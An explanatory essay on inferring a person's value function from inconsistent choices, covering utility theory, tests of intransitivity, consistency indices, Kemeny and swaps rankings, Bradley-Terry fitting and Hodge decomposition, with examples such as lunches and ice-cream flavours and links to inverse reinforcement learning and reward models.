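# Inferring a value function from inconsistent human choices, and whether the inference converges

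## The task and what "best fit" and "converge" mean

Inferring a value function means working out what a person wants from what she chooses. Economists estimate consumers' preferences to predict how people will respond to a tax or a price that nobody has tried yet. Computer scientists want to give a robot or an AI system a goal that nobody knows how to write down, and they call the task inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system, by trial and error, to behave in ways that raise a given score, and the inverse problem is to find the score from the behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and finds that they started independently and arrived at similar mathematics.

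A *value function*, in the broad sense, is any numerical or ordered representation of what a person wants. (Reinforcement learning textbooks use the term more narrowly, for the total reward an agent can expect from a given point on, also called "expected return".) Many proposals for AI need a single, consistent value function because a maximising system needs one thing to maximise. People's choices contradict each other and what people say about themselves, so they do not supply one. Somebody has to decide which choices express a person's values and which are mistakes, and it is far from obvious that observing the person for longer will settle this.

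### A hundred lunches

Suppose a woman eats lunch at the same counter 100 times. She takes crisps 70 times and salad 30 times, but when a colleague asks, she says she would rather eat salad. Her choices and her answer make it difficult to infer what she wants.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) opens with a similar case. A party guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, and the host wonders whether to refill it. Perhaps the guest loves chips, or perhaps he hopes the host will move the bowl away. If the host assumes he wants more because he ate so many, refilling the bowl may make things worse, though the same inference might have been fine with salad. The paper is about online platforms, which similarly infer what users want from clicks and viewing time. Its model splits the user into an impulsive decision-maker and a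 forward-looking one, and counts only the forward-looking one's preferences as the person's actual preferences. This is a stipulation, because the eating alone is equally consistent with counting only the impulsive one's preferences.

### The vocabulary

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a person *prefers* one option to another, such as salad to crisps, if she considers it more desirable or choice-worthy. There is a dispute over what this amounts to. On the "revealed preference" view, popular among economists, preferences merely represent choices, so what she says about salad is irrelevant. Most philosophers and decision theorists think of a preference as a judgement that explains choices, so someone can prefer salad and still eat crisps.

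A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. For someone who prefers salad to crisps, it could give salad 1 and crisps 0. If only the order matters, 100 and 3 would work equally well.

A *policy* describes what an agent does in every situation. Rawat and Rust write it as a probability for each available action in each state. Her policy might be to choose crisps with probability 0.7 at every lunch. It might also be to choose salad if the queue is short and crisps otherwise. If the queue was short on 30 days, the tally would look the same under either policy.

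A *reward function* gives a number to each combination of a state and an action. For example, it might give 1 for eating salad when hungry and 0 for eating crisps when hungry. In the standard set-up, the agent tries to maximise the expected value of r(s₀, a₀) + βr(s₁, a₁) + β²r(s₂, a₂) + …, where r is the reward function, s and a are the state and action at each step, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

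An *error model* is the assumed rule that turns what a person wants into what she actually does, mistakes included. For example, the rule might be that she takes whatever is nearest the till unless she wants something else much more. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls this rule a "planner" and treats it as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy p(R). If p(R) equals the observed policy, then p and R form a planner-reward pair compatible with that policy. The best-known error model is noisy rationality, under which people choose better options more often but not always.

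Last, a *prior* is the set of probabilities an observer gives to the hypotheses before seeing the data, and a *posterior* is the set they give afterwards. For example, an observer might start with a prior of 0.5 that the woman wants salad more than crisps, and have a posterior of 0.25 after seeing a week of her lunches.

### Why there is anything to fit

Choices that do not contradict one another are *coherent*, and for coherent preferences the search for a utility function has a clean answer. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it in 1944. They considered preferences over gambles as well as over sure things, and imposed four conditions:

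- The person can compare any two gambles.
- Her comparisons never run in a circle.
- If she ranks three options from worst to best, some gamble between the worst and the best is exactly as good to her as the middle one.
- Mixing the same third option into two gambles, in the same proportion, never reverses her ranking of them.

Her preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility (the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities).

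The gambles give the numbers their meaning. Suppose going without lunch has utility 0 and salad has utility 1. If she is indifferent between crisps for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of salad and a 1/4 chance of no lunch, then crisps must have utility 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, but once they are fixed, her preferences determine all the other utilities.

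The same theorem implies that no utility function exactly represents preferences that break any of its conditions. Cyclic preferences are the simplest case. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C would need u(A) < u(B) < u(C) < u(A), which is impossible. A subtler case goes back to the economist Maurice Allais, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with a hundred lottery tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many people take the certain money. The second choice is between a lottery in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 pay $2,500, with the remaining tickets paying nothing. Many of the same people choose the chance at $2,500. If $0 has a utility of 0, the first preference requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second requires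 it to be smaller. No utility function can satisfy both, though many people see nothing irrational in choosing this way.

The lunch choices are more plainly inconsistent. If each choice expresses a strict preference, 70 of them require crisps to rank above salad and 30 require the reverse. We can remove the inconsistency by redescribing the options, so that "crisps on a wet Tuesday" and "crisps on a warm Friday" count as different options. The philosopher John Broome argues along these lines that if the context changes how a person sees an option, the description of the option should include the context. Sometimes that is clearly right, but taken far enough it makes every record of choices coherent, because no two lunches are then the same. The resulting utility function is no help in predicting the choice at lunch 101.

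If the choices have no exact representation, we can still look for a *best fit*, the value function that minimises a stated measure of disagreement with the observed choices. For a finite list of options, a best-fitting ranking always exists because there are only finitely many rankings to try. Which ranking fits best depends on the measure. If every lunch counts equally, a ranking with crisps on top gets 30 lunches wrong and one with salad on top gets 70 wrong, so crisps on top fits better. Her remark to the colleague could count too, but the tally of lunches doesn't determine how much weight to give it. If it counts as much as w lunches, the total disagreement is 30 + w for crisps on top and still 70 for salad on top, so salad on top fits better once w exceeds 40.

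### Why not simply copy her?

Imitation learning would avoid these problems because it fits a policy directly to pairs of situations and actions, without assuming that the actions were good. But an accurate copy of the woman eats crisps at 70 lunches out of 100. It repeats her mistakes, whatever they are, and so does no better than she does.

A value function can also help predict choices in situations where there is no past behaviour to copy. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that past behaviour does not directly show what would happen under a lower tax. Economists estimated what Danish car owners wanted under the existing tax, then computed how they would behave under others. They concluded that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue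 and cut carbon dioxide emissions. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

A model trained to imitate people can sometimes outperform all of them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a model which exactly reproduces the mixed behaviour of several experts cannot outperform the best of them, since its score is an average of theirs. The paper then tested chess models that nearly always chose the likeliest move, which amounts to a majority vote, instead of choosing each move as often as the experts did. Models trained only on players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, then played at around 1500, though a model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass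 them. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with simulated experts who each knew only a fifth of a body of facts. A model trained on 100 of them answered over 80 per cent of the questions correctly. Those experts erred independently of one another, but the paper notes that real non-experts often share misconceptions, in which case a vote may not help.

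A copy of her that follows the majority rule chooses crisps at all 100 lunches. This improves on her own choices if she wants crisps, but if crisps are her mistake, the copy makes that mistake every day. Telling which is the case requires knowing what she wants, which is what we were trying to infer.

### The ambitious version

In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah (2018) calls the most demanding form of the project *ambitious value learning*. It means learning from human behaviour an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about, so that an AI system can maximise it and do better for people than they could have done for themselves. Because the proposal is meant to define good behaviour for an AI system, Shah allows unlimited computing power and data. The data could even include how a person would act in any simulated environment, with false memories of the life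 that led there.

A reader objected in the comments on the post that people with different life experiences end up with different values, so the simulations would not all be about the same person. Shah suggested starting every simulation from the person as she is today, with her real memories, but granted that anyone who takes the objection seriously has good reason to think the search for a true human utility function is doomed.

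The researcher Paul Christiano had posed a simpler version of much the same problem. His *easy goal inference problem* assumes unlimited computation and access to the complete human policy, a lookup table of what the person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. For the lunches, the table would list what she takes for every menu, mood and length of queue, and how she would answer every question about her choice, but it would not mark which choices were mistakes.

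Christiano still considers the problem wide open. He accepts that simple error models work well enough in narrow domains such as driving, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. The usual machine learning standard, that a more accurate model is better, does not help because the lookup table is already perfectly accurate and can only mimic the person. An error model would allow an AI system to improve on the person, because it separates the behaviour to keep from the behaviour to discard. If Armstrong and Mindermann are correct, a general preference for simple explanations will not identify the right error model.

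### What "does it converge?" can mean

"Converge" may mean only that the estimate settles. If the woman keeps her habits, the share of crisps will stop moving much after enough lunches, and so will any best fit that depends on that share alone. If she is changing, the estimate may not settle. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches somebody still learning to act well. Depending on how the learner behaves and on the method of inference, it either proves guarantees for the observer or shows that no guarantee is possible. How soon the estimate settles also matters in practice. Shah's list of problems that unlimited data would remove includes using a utility function to choose actions before it has converged.

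A stricter requirement is that the estimate converge to the truth. Statisticians call an estimator with this property "consistent", which has nothing to do with whether the choices contradict each other. They call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. Some failures of identifiability are harmless, such as the fact that no observation of behaviour fixes the zero point or the unit of a utility function. A failure is serious if the estimate converges to ranking crisps above salad when the person wants salad.

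That assumes there is a true value function that the estimate could miss. Shah defends this assumption against people who say that human contradictions rule it out. He suggests imagining a ranking of every possible course of action, taking the best, and finding a utility function for which it is optimal. Such a function exists as long as the ranking does. Another reader answered that "best" relies on a standard that nobody knows how to spell out, and Shah agreed that he was speaking normatively. His argument shows that incoherent choices do not by themselves make the idea of a true value function meaningless, but it gives no method for finding that function.

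Then there is the matter of whether observers who start from different priors end up with the same answer. If they do not, at most one of them is right. If they do, they may all be wrong together, because none of them gave any probability to the way she really makes her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann show in one line why the prior has so much influence. The support that a policy π lends to a reward function R is

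P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p),

a sum over all error models p, each weighted by its prior probability P(p). Without those weights the sum has no value, so an observer needs an opinion about how people err before a single lunch can count for or against salad. Suppose one observer is certain that people usually take what they want, and another is certain that at this counter they usually give in to what they would rather avoid. After the same hundred lunches the first is all but sure that she wants crisps and the second that she wants salad, and further lunches at the same rate only make each of them surer.

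## Finding out how the choices are inconsistent

A more detailed record of choices than a simple tally may show whether the contradictions are random or follow a pattern, whether they depend on the wording of the question, and whether they come from the same person. These distinctions matter because collecting more choices resolves some contradictions but only confirms others.

### Four sources of contradiction

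People most commonly contradict themselves by giving different answers to the same question. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) points out that people who choose repeatedly between the same two things often choose differently on different occasions, even when nothing suggests that their tastes have changed. Some of these differences may be random slips, as when a woman who wants vanilla ice cream misreads the board or isn't paying attention. Repeating the choice averages out her slips as long as she makes them less than half the time. If she slips on one choice in five, she has about a 97 per cent chance of choosing vanilla on most of ten occasions. But if she makes the same mistake more than half the time, her choices look exactly like a preference for the other flavour.

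A person's preferences may form a cycle even if they answer each question the same way every time. Tversky's example is an employer who hires the more intelligent of two applicants unless their IQ scores are very close, in which case he doesn't trust the difference and hires the more experienced one. Suppose he ignores gaps of three points or less, the applicants score 120, 122 and 124, and those with lower scores have more experience. He prefers 120 to 122, 122 to 124, and 124 to 120. He will make the same choices next week, so repeating the questions only makes the cycle clearer.

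Choices can also depend on the wording of the question, the menu or the time. In *Comparative Rationality*, Ribeiro imagines someone in a bar who chooses beer a over b, c over b, and c over a, which gives the ranking c, a, b. But he picks a from a menu of all three. An observer who offers him only pairs will become more and more certain that he likes c best, while one who offers only the full menu will become just as certain that he likes a best. Averaging over settings helps only if their effects cancel. In *The Swaps Index for Consumer Choice*, Lu and Netzer (2023) prove that, under some further conditions, the preference closest to a person's choices is her true preference if the effects of framing average out across frames. These effects may not average out when a shop chooses how to frame its offers.

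Choices may also look inconsistent because the observer has pooled consistent people who disagree. Suppose Ann ranks vanilla over chocolate over mint, Ben ranks chocolate over mint over vanilla, and Cal ranks mint over vanilla over chocolate. Two of the three prefer vanilla to chocolate, two prefer chocolate to mint, and two prefer mint to vanilla, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Asking all three people again, however many times, doesn't remove the cycle. The observer needs to know who made each choice to discover that each person is consistent.

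### Two tests and thirty ice creams

Suppose a woman chooses between two flavours at a time, ten times for each pair. She picks vanilla over chocolate 8 times, chocolate over mint 7 times, and mint over vanilla 6 times.

Under Tversky's test, someone who chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, should choose x over z at least half the time. This condition is called *weak stochastic transitivity*. The woman's choices violate it because she usually chooses vanilla over chocolate, chocolate over mint, and mint over vanilla. Someone with one fixed ranking who makes mistakes less than half the time on every pair cannot produce such a cycle in the long run.

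A person whose ranking shifts can make choices that form a cycle. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of an academic who lets her student propose two meeting places and always picks the one closer to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. Over the term she chooses place A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, though her preferences on any given day are coherent. Mathematically, her three daily rankings are equivalent to the separate rankings of Ann, Ben and Cal.

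A different test allows for this. Consider the statements "vanilla over chocolate", "chocolate over mint" and "mint over vanilla". A coherent ranking can agree with at most two of them, since agreeing with all three would be a cycle. If the woman's ranking changes from day to day, the number of statements she agrees with is still at most two on average. Therefore

P(vanilla over chocolate) + P(chocolate over mint) + P(mint over vanilla) ≤ 2.

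This is the *triangle inequality*. The ice-cream shares add up to 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.1, so no mixture of coherent rankings has exactly these shares. With up to five options, if the shares satisfy every inequality of this kind, some mixture of coherent rankings fits them.

The two tests can disagree in either direction. The academic fails the majority test but passes the other, because her shares add up to exactly 2. Regenwetter and colleagues contrast her with a colleague who chooses A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent of the time, and A over C 70 per cent of the time. His majorities are coherent, but he chooses C over A 30 per cent of the time, so his shares add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which is over the limit of 2. They conclude that only his rationality is in doubt.

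Even his choices could come from a fixed ranking of A, B, C, if he slips 10 per cent of the time between A and B, 10 per cent between B and C, and 30 per cent between A and C. That would be odd, since one would expect people to slip least when comparing their best option with their worst. But the triangle inequality cannot rule it out, because that test assumes people never slip. The majority test suits a fixed ranking with slips, while the triangle inequality suits a shifting ranking without them, so an observer who picks one of the tests has already made an assumption about how people err.

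The woman fails both, but ten choices per pair are weak evidence. Suppose her ranking does shift, and in the long run the three shares are 0.75, 0.65 and 0.6, which add up to 2. Her tallies from ten choices of each pair would still add up to 21 or more out of 30 over 40 per cent of the time. The evidence for the majority cycle is also weak. The cycle depends on mint beating vanilla by six to four, and a fair coin gives at least six heads in ten tosses 38 per cent of the time. If she chose every scoop by tossing a coin, she would produce a majority cycle about one time in nine. If her observed shares stayed the same, it would take roughly 170 choices per pair to reject the triangle inequality at the usual 5 per cent level. Over that many choices she might tire of ice cream, which would itself change her preferences.

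### Tversky's gambles

For his best-known experiment, Tversky designed five gambles that he thought would produce cycles. They ranged from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. He printed the prizes as numbers but showed the probabilities only as sectors of a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. He expected some people to choose the bigger prize when two gambles were neighbours in the series and the better odds when they were far apart, which is how the employer treats experience and IQ.

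Tversky tested eighteen Harvard undergraduates in a preliminary session and kept the eight whose choices showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between each pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember their earlier answers. One participant took the bigger prize in 75 to 85 per cent of choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the smallest prize over the biggest 85 per cent of the time. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices, and Tversky counted five of these as statistically significant. Another participant later described using the method Tversky had predicted. This participant didn't think the method would lead to circular choices, but wasn't sure.

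Tversky wanted to know whether anyone could produce cycles reliably. His experiment could not show how common they are, and he did not claim that it did. Whether it produced them reliably is disputed. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, a 1985 re-analysis corrected an error in his significance test, and only one of the violations remained significant. They then applied the triangle inequality to the same data. Six of the eight participants violated it, but only one significantly. The participant with the 85 per cent reversal broke six of the 20 inequalities, none by much. Deviations that large would not be surprising from someone with shifting but coherent preferences (p = 0.34).

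They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students at the University of Illinois. Each student made 20 choices for every pair in three sets of gambles: an updated version of Tversky's, a set with equal expected values, and a set with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Of the 54 records, 23 satisfied every inequality exactly and only two, both from the same student, violated them significantly. At the 5 per cent level, chance alone could produce two or three such violations. The test detected 77 per cent of simulated records from people whose true shares were outside the limits, although cycles that only just cross the limits would be harder to detect. The students also had no way of saying "I don't mind", so some of what looks like shifting preference may be indifference.

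This explanation does not fit some participants. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reviews four replications of Tversky's experiment. Other researchers had used Bayesian methods to compare how well a coherent model and an unrestricted one predicted each person's choices in these replications. They found strong evidence against the triangle inequalities for about a quarter of participants, and against the majority condition for over a fifth. "Strong" meant that the choices were less than 0.3 times as probable under the coherent model as under the unrestricted one, which is not a very high bar. At least one of the replications used people selected for their apparent tendency to choose in circles. A quarter is therefore probably too high for people in general, even with gambles that Tversky designed to elicit circular choices.

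Other options may bring out cycles more easily. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries around the fact that "likely to pay more than" can be circular. For example, suppose that lottery A pays 2, 4 or 9, lottery B pays 1, 6 or 8, and lottery C pays 3, 5 or 7, with equal chances for each prize. A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations, B pays more than C in five, and C pays more than A in five. Anyone who always takes the lottery that is likelier to pay more will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna found that cycles could be the most common pattern of choice with their lotteries, even after considering whether coherent but variable preferences could explain them. So stable cycles seem rare unless somebody chooses the options to produce them.

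### Budgets, wording and menus

Milder contradictions are common. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested 1,182 adults from a panel representing the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each participant divided points between two accounts 25 times, knowing that a random draw would decide which account paid out. The exchange rate between the accounts changed every time, so choices could contradict one another even though nobody answered the same question twice.

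They measured the contradictions with an index devised by the economist Sydney Afriat. Suppose someone spends £10 on basket A when basket B would have cost £9. She seems to prefer A, since she could have had B and kept the change. Later, at different prices, she spends £10 on B when A would have cost £8, so now she seems to prefer B. Afriat's index is the fraction to which we must cut all her budgets to make the contradiction disappear. If we cut them to just below 90 per cent, she could not have afforded B on the first occasion, so that choice no longer counts as evidence that she prefers A, and her index is 0.9. Someone whose choices never conflict in this way scores 1, and Afriat proved that some utility function then fits all her choices.

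Choi and colleagues report that the Dutch participants scored 0.881 on average, against 0.659 for simulated people who chose at random. Only 22.8 per cent of participants had no contradictions, but 45.2 per cent scored above 0.95, a threshold that the economist Hal Varian suggested for being close enough to consistent.

The index does not distinguish between the causes of inconsistency. Choi and colleagues list mistakes in calculating or carrying out a choice, rules of thumb, framing effects and reference points that change during the experiment, and any of these could lower a score. A high score also doesn't guarantee good choices. Someone who splits the points equally every time to avoid thinking gets a perfect 1. The scores may also be of little use for judging individuals, since Nitsch and colleagues (2022) found that measurements of this kind had low reliability in eight datasets with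 over 1,600 participants in total.

Wording can change people's choices substantially. In a problem that Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, a disease will kill 600 people unless the authorities act. One group of participants could save 200 people for certain or take a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72 per cent preferred the certain option. Another group read the same certain outcome described as 400 people dying, and only 22 per cent preferred it to the equivalent gamble. In 2014 the Many Labs project, a large collaboration to replicate psychological findings, repeated the experiment with 36 samples and found the same shift, though a smaller one. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but a gap that wide implies that many people would have answered differently if they had read the other version. Repeating either version alone would not have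 revealed this.

In an experiment published in 2022, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck tested whether people regard such contradictions in their own choices as mistakes. Participants first said which rules they wanted their choices to follow, such as never choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. They then chose between lotteries. If they broke a rule they had endorsed, they could change their choices, give up the rule, or leave the conflict alone. They endorsed the standard rules of rational choice 85 per cent of the time and deliberately opposite rules 10 per cent of the time. They were also more willing to change their choices to fit the standard rules than to fit the opposite ones.

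Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, re-analysed the data rule by rule and found that this readiness held for only two of the six rules: the one that forbids cycles and the one that forbids the menu effect of the man in the bar, who should not pick a from three beers if he picks c over a when those are the only two. A preregistered replication with 451 new participants confirmed the result for menus, with smaller effects. There was no sign that participants saw it as a mistake to violate the condition that people break in Allais's lotteries. They may disagree with the condition, but Bayle and colleagues suggest instead that violations involving complicated lotteries are hard to recognise, even with a prompt. If the participants do disagree, an observer who treats every violation as a mistake will "correct" choices that they would stand by.

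## Fitting one ranking or utility function to contradictory choices

No single ranking of ice cream flavours fits all of the woman's choices. In ten choices between each pair, she took vanilla over chocolate 8 times, chocolate over mint 7 times and mint over vanilla 6 times, so any ranking contradicts at least one of the three majorities. Which ranking fits best depends on how disagreement is measured. An observer can look for the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices, the utilities that make her choices most probable, or the utilities whose differences fit the margins between flavours with the least squared error. All three methods put vanilla first, but the first ranks chocolate above mint, while the other two tie them.

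### Counting contradicted choices

With three flavours there are only six possible rankings, so we can check each one.

| Ranking, best first | Contradicted, vanilla or chocolate | Contradicted, chocolate or mint | Contradicted, mint or vanilla | Total out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vanilla, chocolate, mint | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| mint, vanilla, chocolate | 2 | 7 | 4 | 13 |
| vanilla, mint, chocolate | 2 | 7 | 6 | 15 |
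| chocolate, mint, vanilla | 8 | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| chocolate, vanilla, mint | 8 | 3 | 6 | 17 |
| mint, chocolate, vanilla | 8 | 7 | 4 | 19 |

The best ranking keeps her two larger majorities and overrules the smallest one, the six times she took mint over vanilla.

The mathematician John Kemeny proposed this criterion for combining the rankings of several voters. The *Kemeny distance* between two rankings is the number of pairs that they put in opposite orders. For example, the top two rankings in the table put mint and vanilla in opposite orders, and also mint and chocolate, so the distance between them is 2. Kemeny's rule selects the ranking with the smallest total distance from the voters' rankings. Each of the woman's choices acts as a vote on one pair.

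Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) point out an advantage of the rule in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*: an option that beats every other option head to head always comes first. The main disadvantage is the amount of computation the search can take. Ten flavours have about 3.6 million possible rankings, and twenty have over two quintillion. Cleverer methods avoid checking them all, but the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that stays fast in the worst cases as the number of options grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. When the choices come from voters, the problem is NP-hard even with only four voters.

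There may also be more than one best ranking. If the woman had chosen only once per pair and her three choices had formed a cycle, three rankings would tie, each contradicting one choice. The forum post *Turning some inconsistent preferences into consistent ones* reports that its repair algorithm often returns several answers for similar reasons.

Larger menus raise a further question, because some contradictions look worse than others. Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, count the options on the menu that a ranking places above the chosen one. They call these *swaps*, since the chosen option would have to change places with each of them to come out on top. If f(A, a) is the share of observations in which someone faced menu A and chose a, the best ranking P minimises

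Σ f(A, a) × (number of options in A that P ranks above a).

The minimum is the *swaps index*. When every menu has two options, it is just the share of contradicted choices, here 11/30.

Suppose the woman also chooses once from all three flavours, and takes mint. The ranking vanilla, chocolate, mint needs two swaps to fit this choice, bringing its total to 13. The ranking mint, vanilla, chocolate needs none, so its total stays at 13 and the two rankings tie. If we counted the new choice as a single contradiction, as in an older measure by Houtman and Maks, vanilla, chocolate, mint would still have the lower total, 12 against 13.

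Apesteguia and Ballester justify the swaps index by proving that it is the only measure, apart from the choice of unit, that meets seven conditions. One is that the names of the options make no difference. Another is that a mistaken choice from a large menu counts as much as the same choice made from two smaller menus that share only the chosen option and together contain all the others. Under these conditions, passing over two better flavours is twice as bad as passing over one. That seems reasonable if she compared the mint with each of the others and got both comparisons wrong. If she just took the nearest tub, she made one mistake, and it is hard to see why a longer menu should make it count double.

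The two measures can rank people differently. Apesteguia and Ballester applied both to an earlier experiment in which 128 children and young adults each chose from 11 menus. The choices of 70 participants were fully consistent. One of the others would have been consistent without two of her 11 choices, but those two needed five swaps. Another would have had to drop three choices, which needed only one swap each. The first participant is therefore more consistent by the number of choices dropped, and the second by the number of swaps. Such reversals cannot have been common, since the correlation between the two orderings of the inconsistent participants was 0.97.

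### Making the choices as probable as possible

A ranking does not indicate how much she prefers one flavour to another. The *Bradley-Terry model* gives each option a utility u and assumes that

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(u(y) − u(x))).

If two flavours have equal utility, she chooses each half the time. If one is ahead by 1, she chooses it about 73 per cent of the time, and if it is ahead by 3, about 95 per cent. This is noisy rationality for menus of two. The best fit is the set of utilities that gives the highest probability to all the choices together. Equivalently, it minimises the sum of

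log(1 + exp(u(rejected) − u(chosen)))

over all the choices. A confident prediction that turns out wrong therefore costs much more than a hesitant one.

The forum post *Inferring utility functions from locally non-transitive preferences* explains where such a formula could come from. Suppose that each time someone looks at an option, she perceives its true utility plus a random error with a bell-shaped distribution. The difference between two perceived utilities then also has a bell-shaped distribution, and the probability that the better option looks better is an S-shaped function of the difference in true utility. The Bradley-Terry formula closely approximates this function and is easier to work with. AI developers also use it to train *reward models*. People compare pairs of an AI system's outputs, and a neural network learns to give higher scores to the outputs they chose.

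In the ice-cream data, she faced each pair equally often, so the model ranks the flavours by how many times she chose each one in total. Vanilla has 8 + 4 = 12 wins, chocolate has 2 + 7 = 9, and mint has 3 + 6 = 9, so chocolate and mint get the same utility. Vanilla won 12 of its 20 comparisons, so the model predicts that she will choose it over either of the others 60 per cent of the time. Its utility must therefore be higher than theirs by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

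These predictions are poor, each off by two scoops in ten. The model predicts that vanilla beats chocolate six times in ten, but it won eight. It predicts five wins for chocolate over mint, but there were seven. It predicts six wins for vanilla over mint, but there were four. Even so, no other utilities make her choices more probable.

If each option has its own utility, this fit takes little computation even with many options. Every local minimum of the misfit is then also a global minimum, so a computer can start anywhere and improve the utilities in small steps without getting stuck at a worse fit. But if she had never turned vanilla down, a larger lead for vanilla would always fit slightly better, so no finite lead would fit best. Observers usually deal with this by penalising extreme utilities.

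The Bradley-Terry model sometimes ranks a different option first than the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices. Suppose someone chooses A over B 6 times out of 10, A over C 6 times out of 10, and B over C all 10 times. The ranking A, B, C contradicts the fewest choices, 8, while B, A, C contradicts 10. But Bradley-Terry ranks B first because B has 14 wins to A's 12, even though the person usually chooses A over B. B's perfect record against C puts it ahead. This makes sense if people choose more reliably when they care more, because the record is then evidence that B is far better than C, while A is only a little better than C. If B and C are simply easy to compare, perhaps because C is a smaller helping of B, the perfect record is no evidence of how much the person likes B.

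### Splitting the margins into a utility and a cycle

Jiang and colleagues start from the *margin* by which she prefers one option to another. One way to measure it is to subtract the share of choices against an option from the share in its favour. Vanilla's margin over chocolate is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, chocolate's over mint is 0.4, and mint's over vanilla is 0.2. They then look for utilities whose differences come as close as possible to these margins, by minimising

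Σ w(x, y) × (u(x) − u(y) − m(x, y))²,

where m(x, y) is the margin of x over y and w(x, y) is the number of times she compared them. The sum has one term for each pair.

If the margins were exact differences in utility, they would add up to zero around the circle from vanilla to chocolate to mint and back, just as the climbs and descents on a round walk cancel out. They actually add up to 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.2. Least squares spreads this excess evenly, 0.4 to each pair, and leaves the rest for the utilities to explain:

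- vanilla over chocolate: 0.6 = 0.2 + 0.4
- chocolate over mint: 0.4 = 0 + 0.4
- mint over vanilla: 0.2 = −0.2 + 0.4

The first number after each equals sign is a difference in utility, so vanilla is 0.2 ahead of both chocolate and mint, which tie again. The second is a pure cycle, in which she prefers each flavour to the next by the same amount. This split is called the *Hodge decomposition*, and it is unique. Summed over the three pairs, the squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the original margins. Here the utility part contributes 0.04 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.08 and the cycle contributes 3 × 0.16 = 0.48, out of a total of 0.56. So about 86 per cent of the squared margin is cyclic, and no utility function can account for it.

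Jiang and colleagues argue that every ranking should come with a measure like this as a "certificate of reliability". They tried it on ratings of six films by Netflix customers. When they measured the margins by the share of viewers who rated one film above another, 30 per cent of the squared margin was cyclic. Most of the order seemed fairly sound, but *Witness* and *October Sky* were involved in large cycles, and they concluded that nobody should trust the placing of those two. The order of the pair also changed when they measured the margins differently.

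With many options, the location of the cycles affects which comparisons in the overall ranking are reliable. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets whose collective preferences are cyclic among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and also among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. The overall ranking is then reliable for comparisons between the groups but not within them. If the data lack some pairs, there can also be longer cycles that do not show up in any set of three options. The decomposition measures these longer cycles separately.

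Least squares can use the size of a margin even with only one comparison per pair. An introduction to the method by the American Mathematical Society (2012) uses three college football results from 2010 as an example. Oklahoma beat Texas Tech by 39 points, Texas Tech beat Missouri by 7, and Missouri beat Oklahoma by 9. Each team has one win and one loss, so counting contradictions leaves three rankings tied, and counting wins leaves all three teams tied. Applied to the point differences, least squares puts Oklahoma first, about 9 points ahead of Missouri and 21 ahead of Texas Tech. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether a 39-point win is stronger evidence than a 7-point one.

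The answer can also depend on the scale. We could measure each margin by the logarithm of the odds, which is how the Bradley-Terry model relates choices to utilities, instead of subtracting shares. Vanilla's margin over chocolate then becomes log(8/2), chocolate's over mint log(7/3) and mint's over vanilla log(6/4). Least squares now puts mint ahead of chocolate by 0.03, and 83 per cent of the squared margin is cyclic. So from the same thirty choices, we can conclude that she prefers chocolate to mint, likes them equally, or slightly prefers mint.

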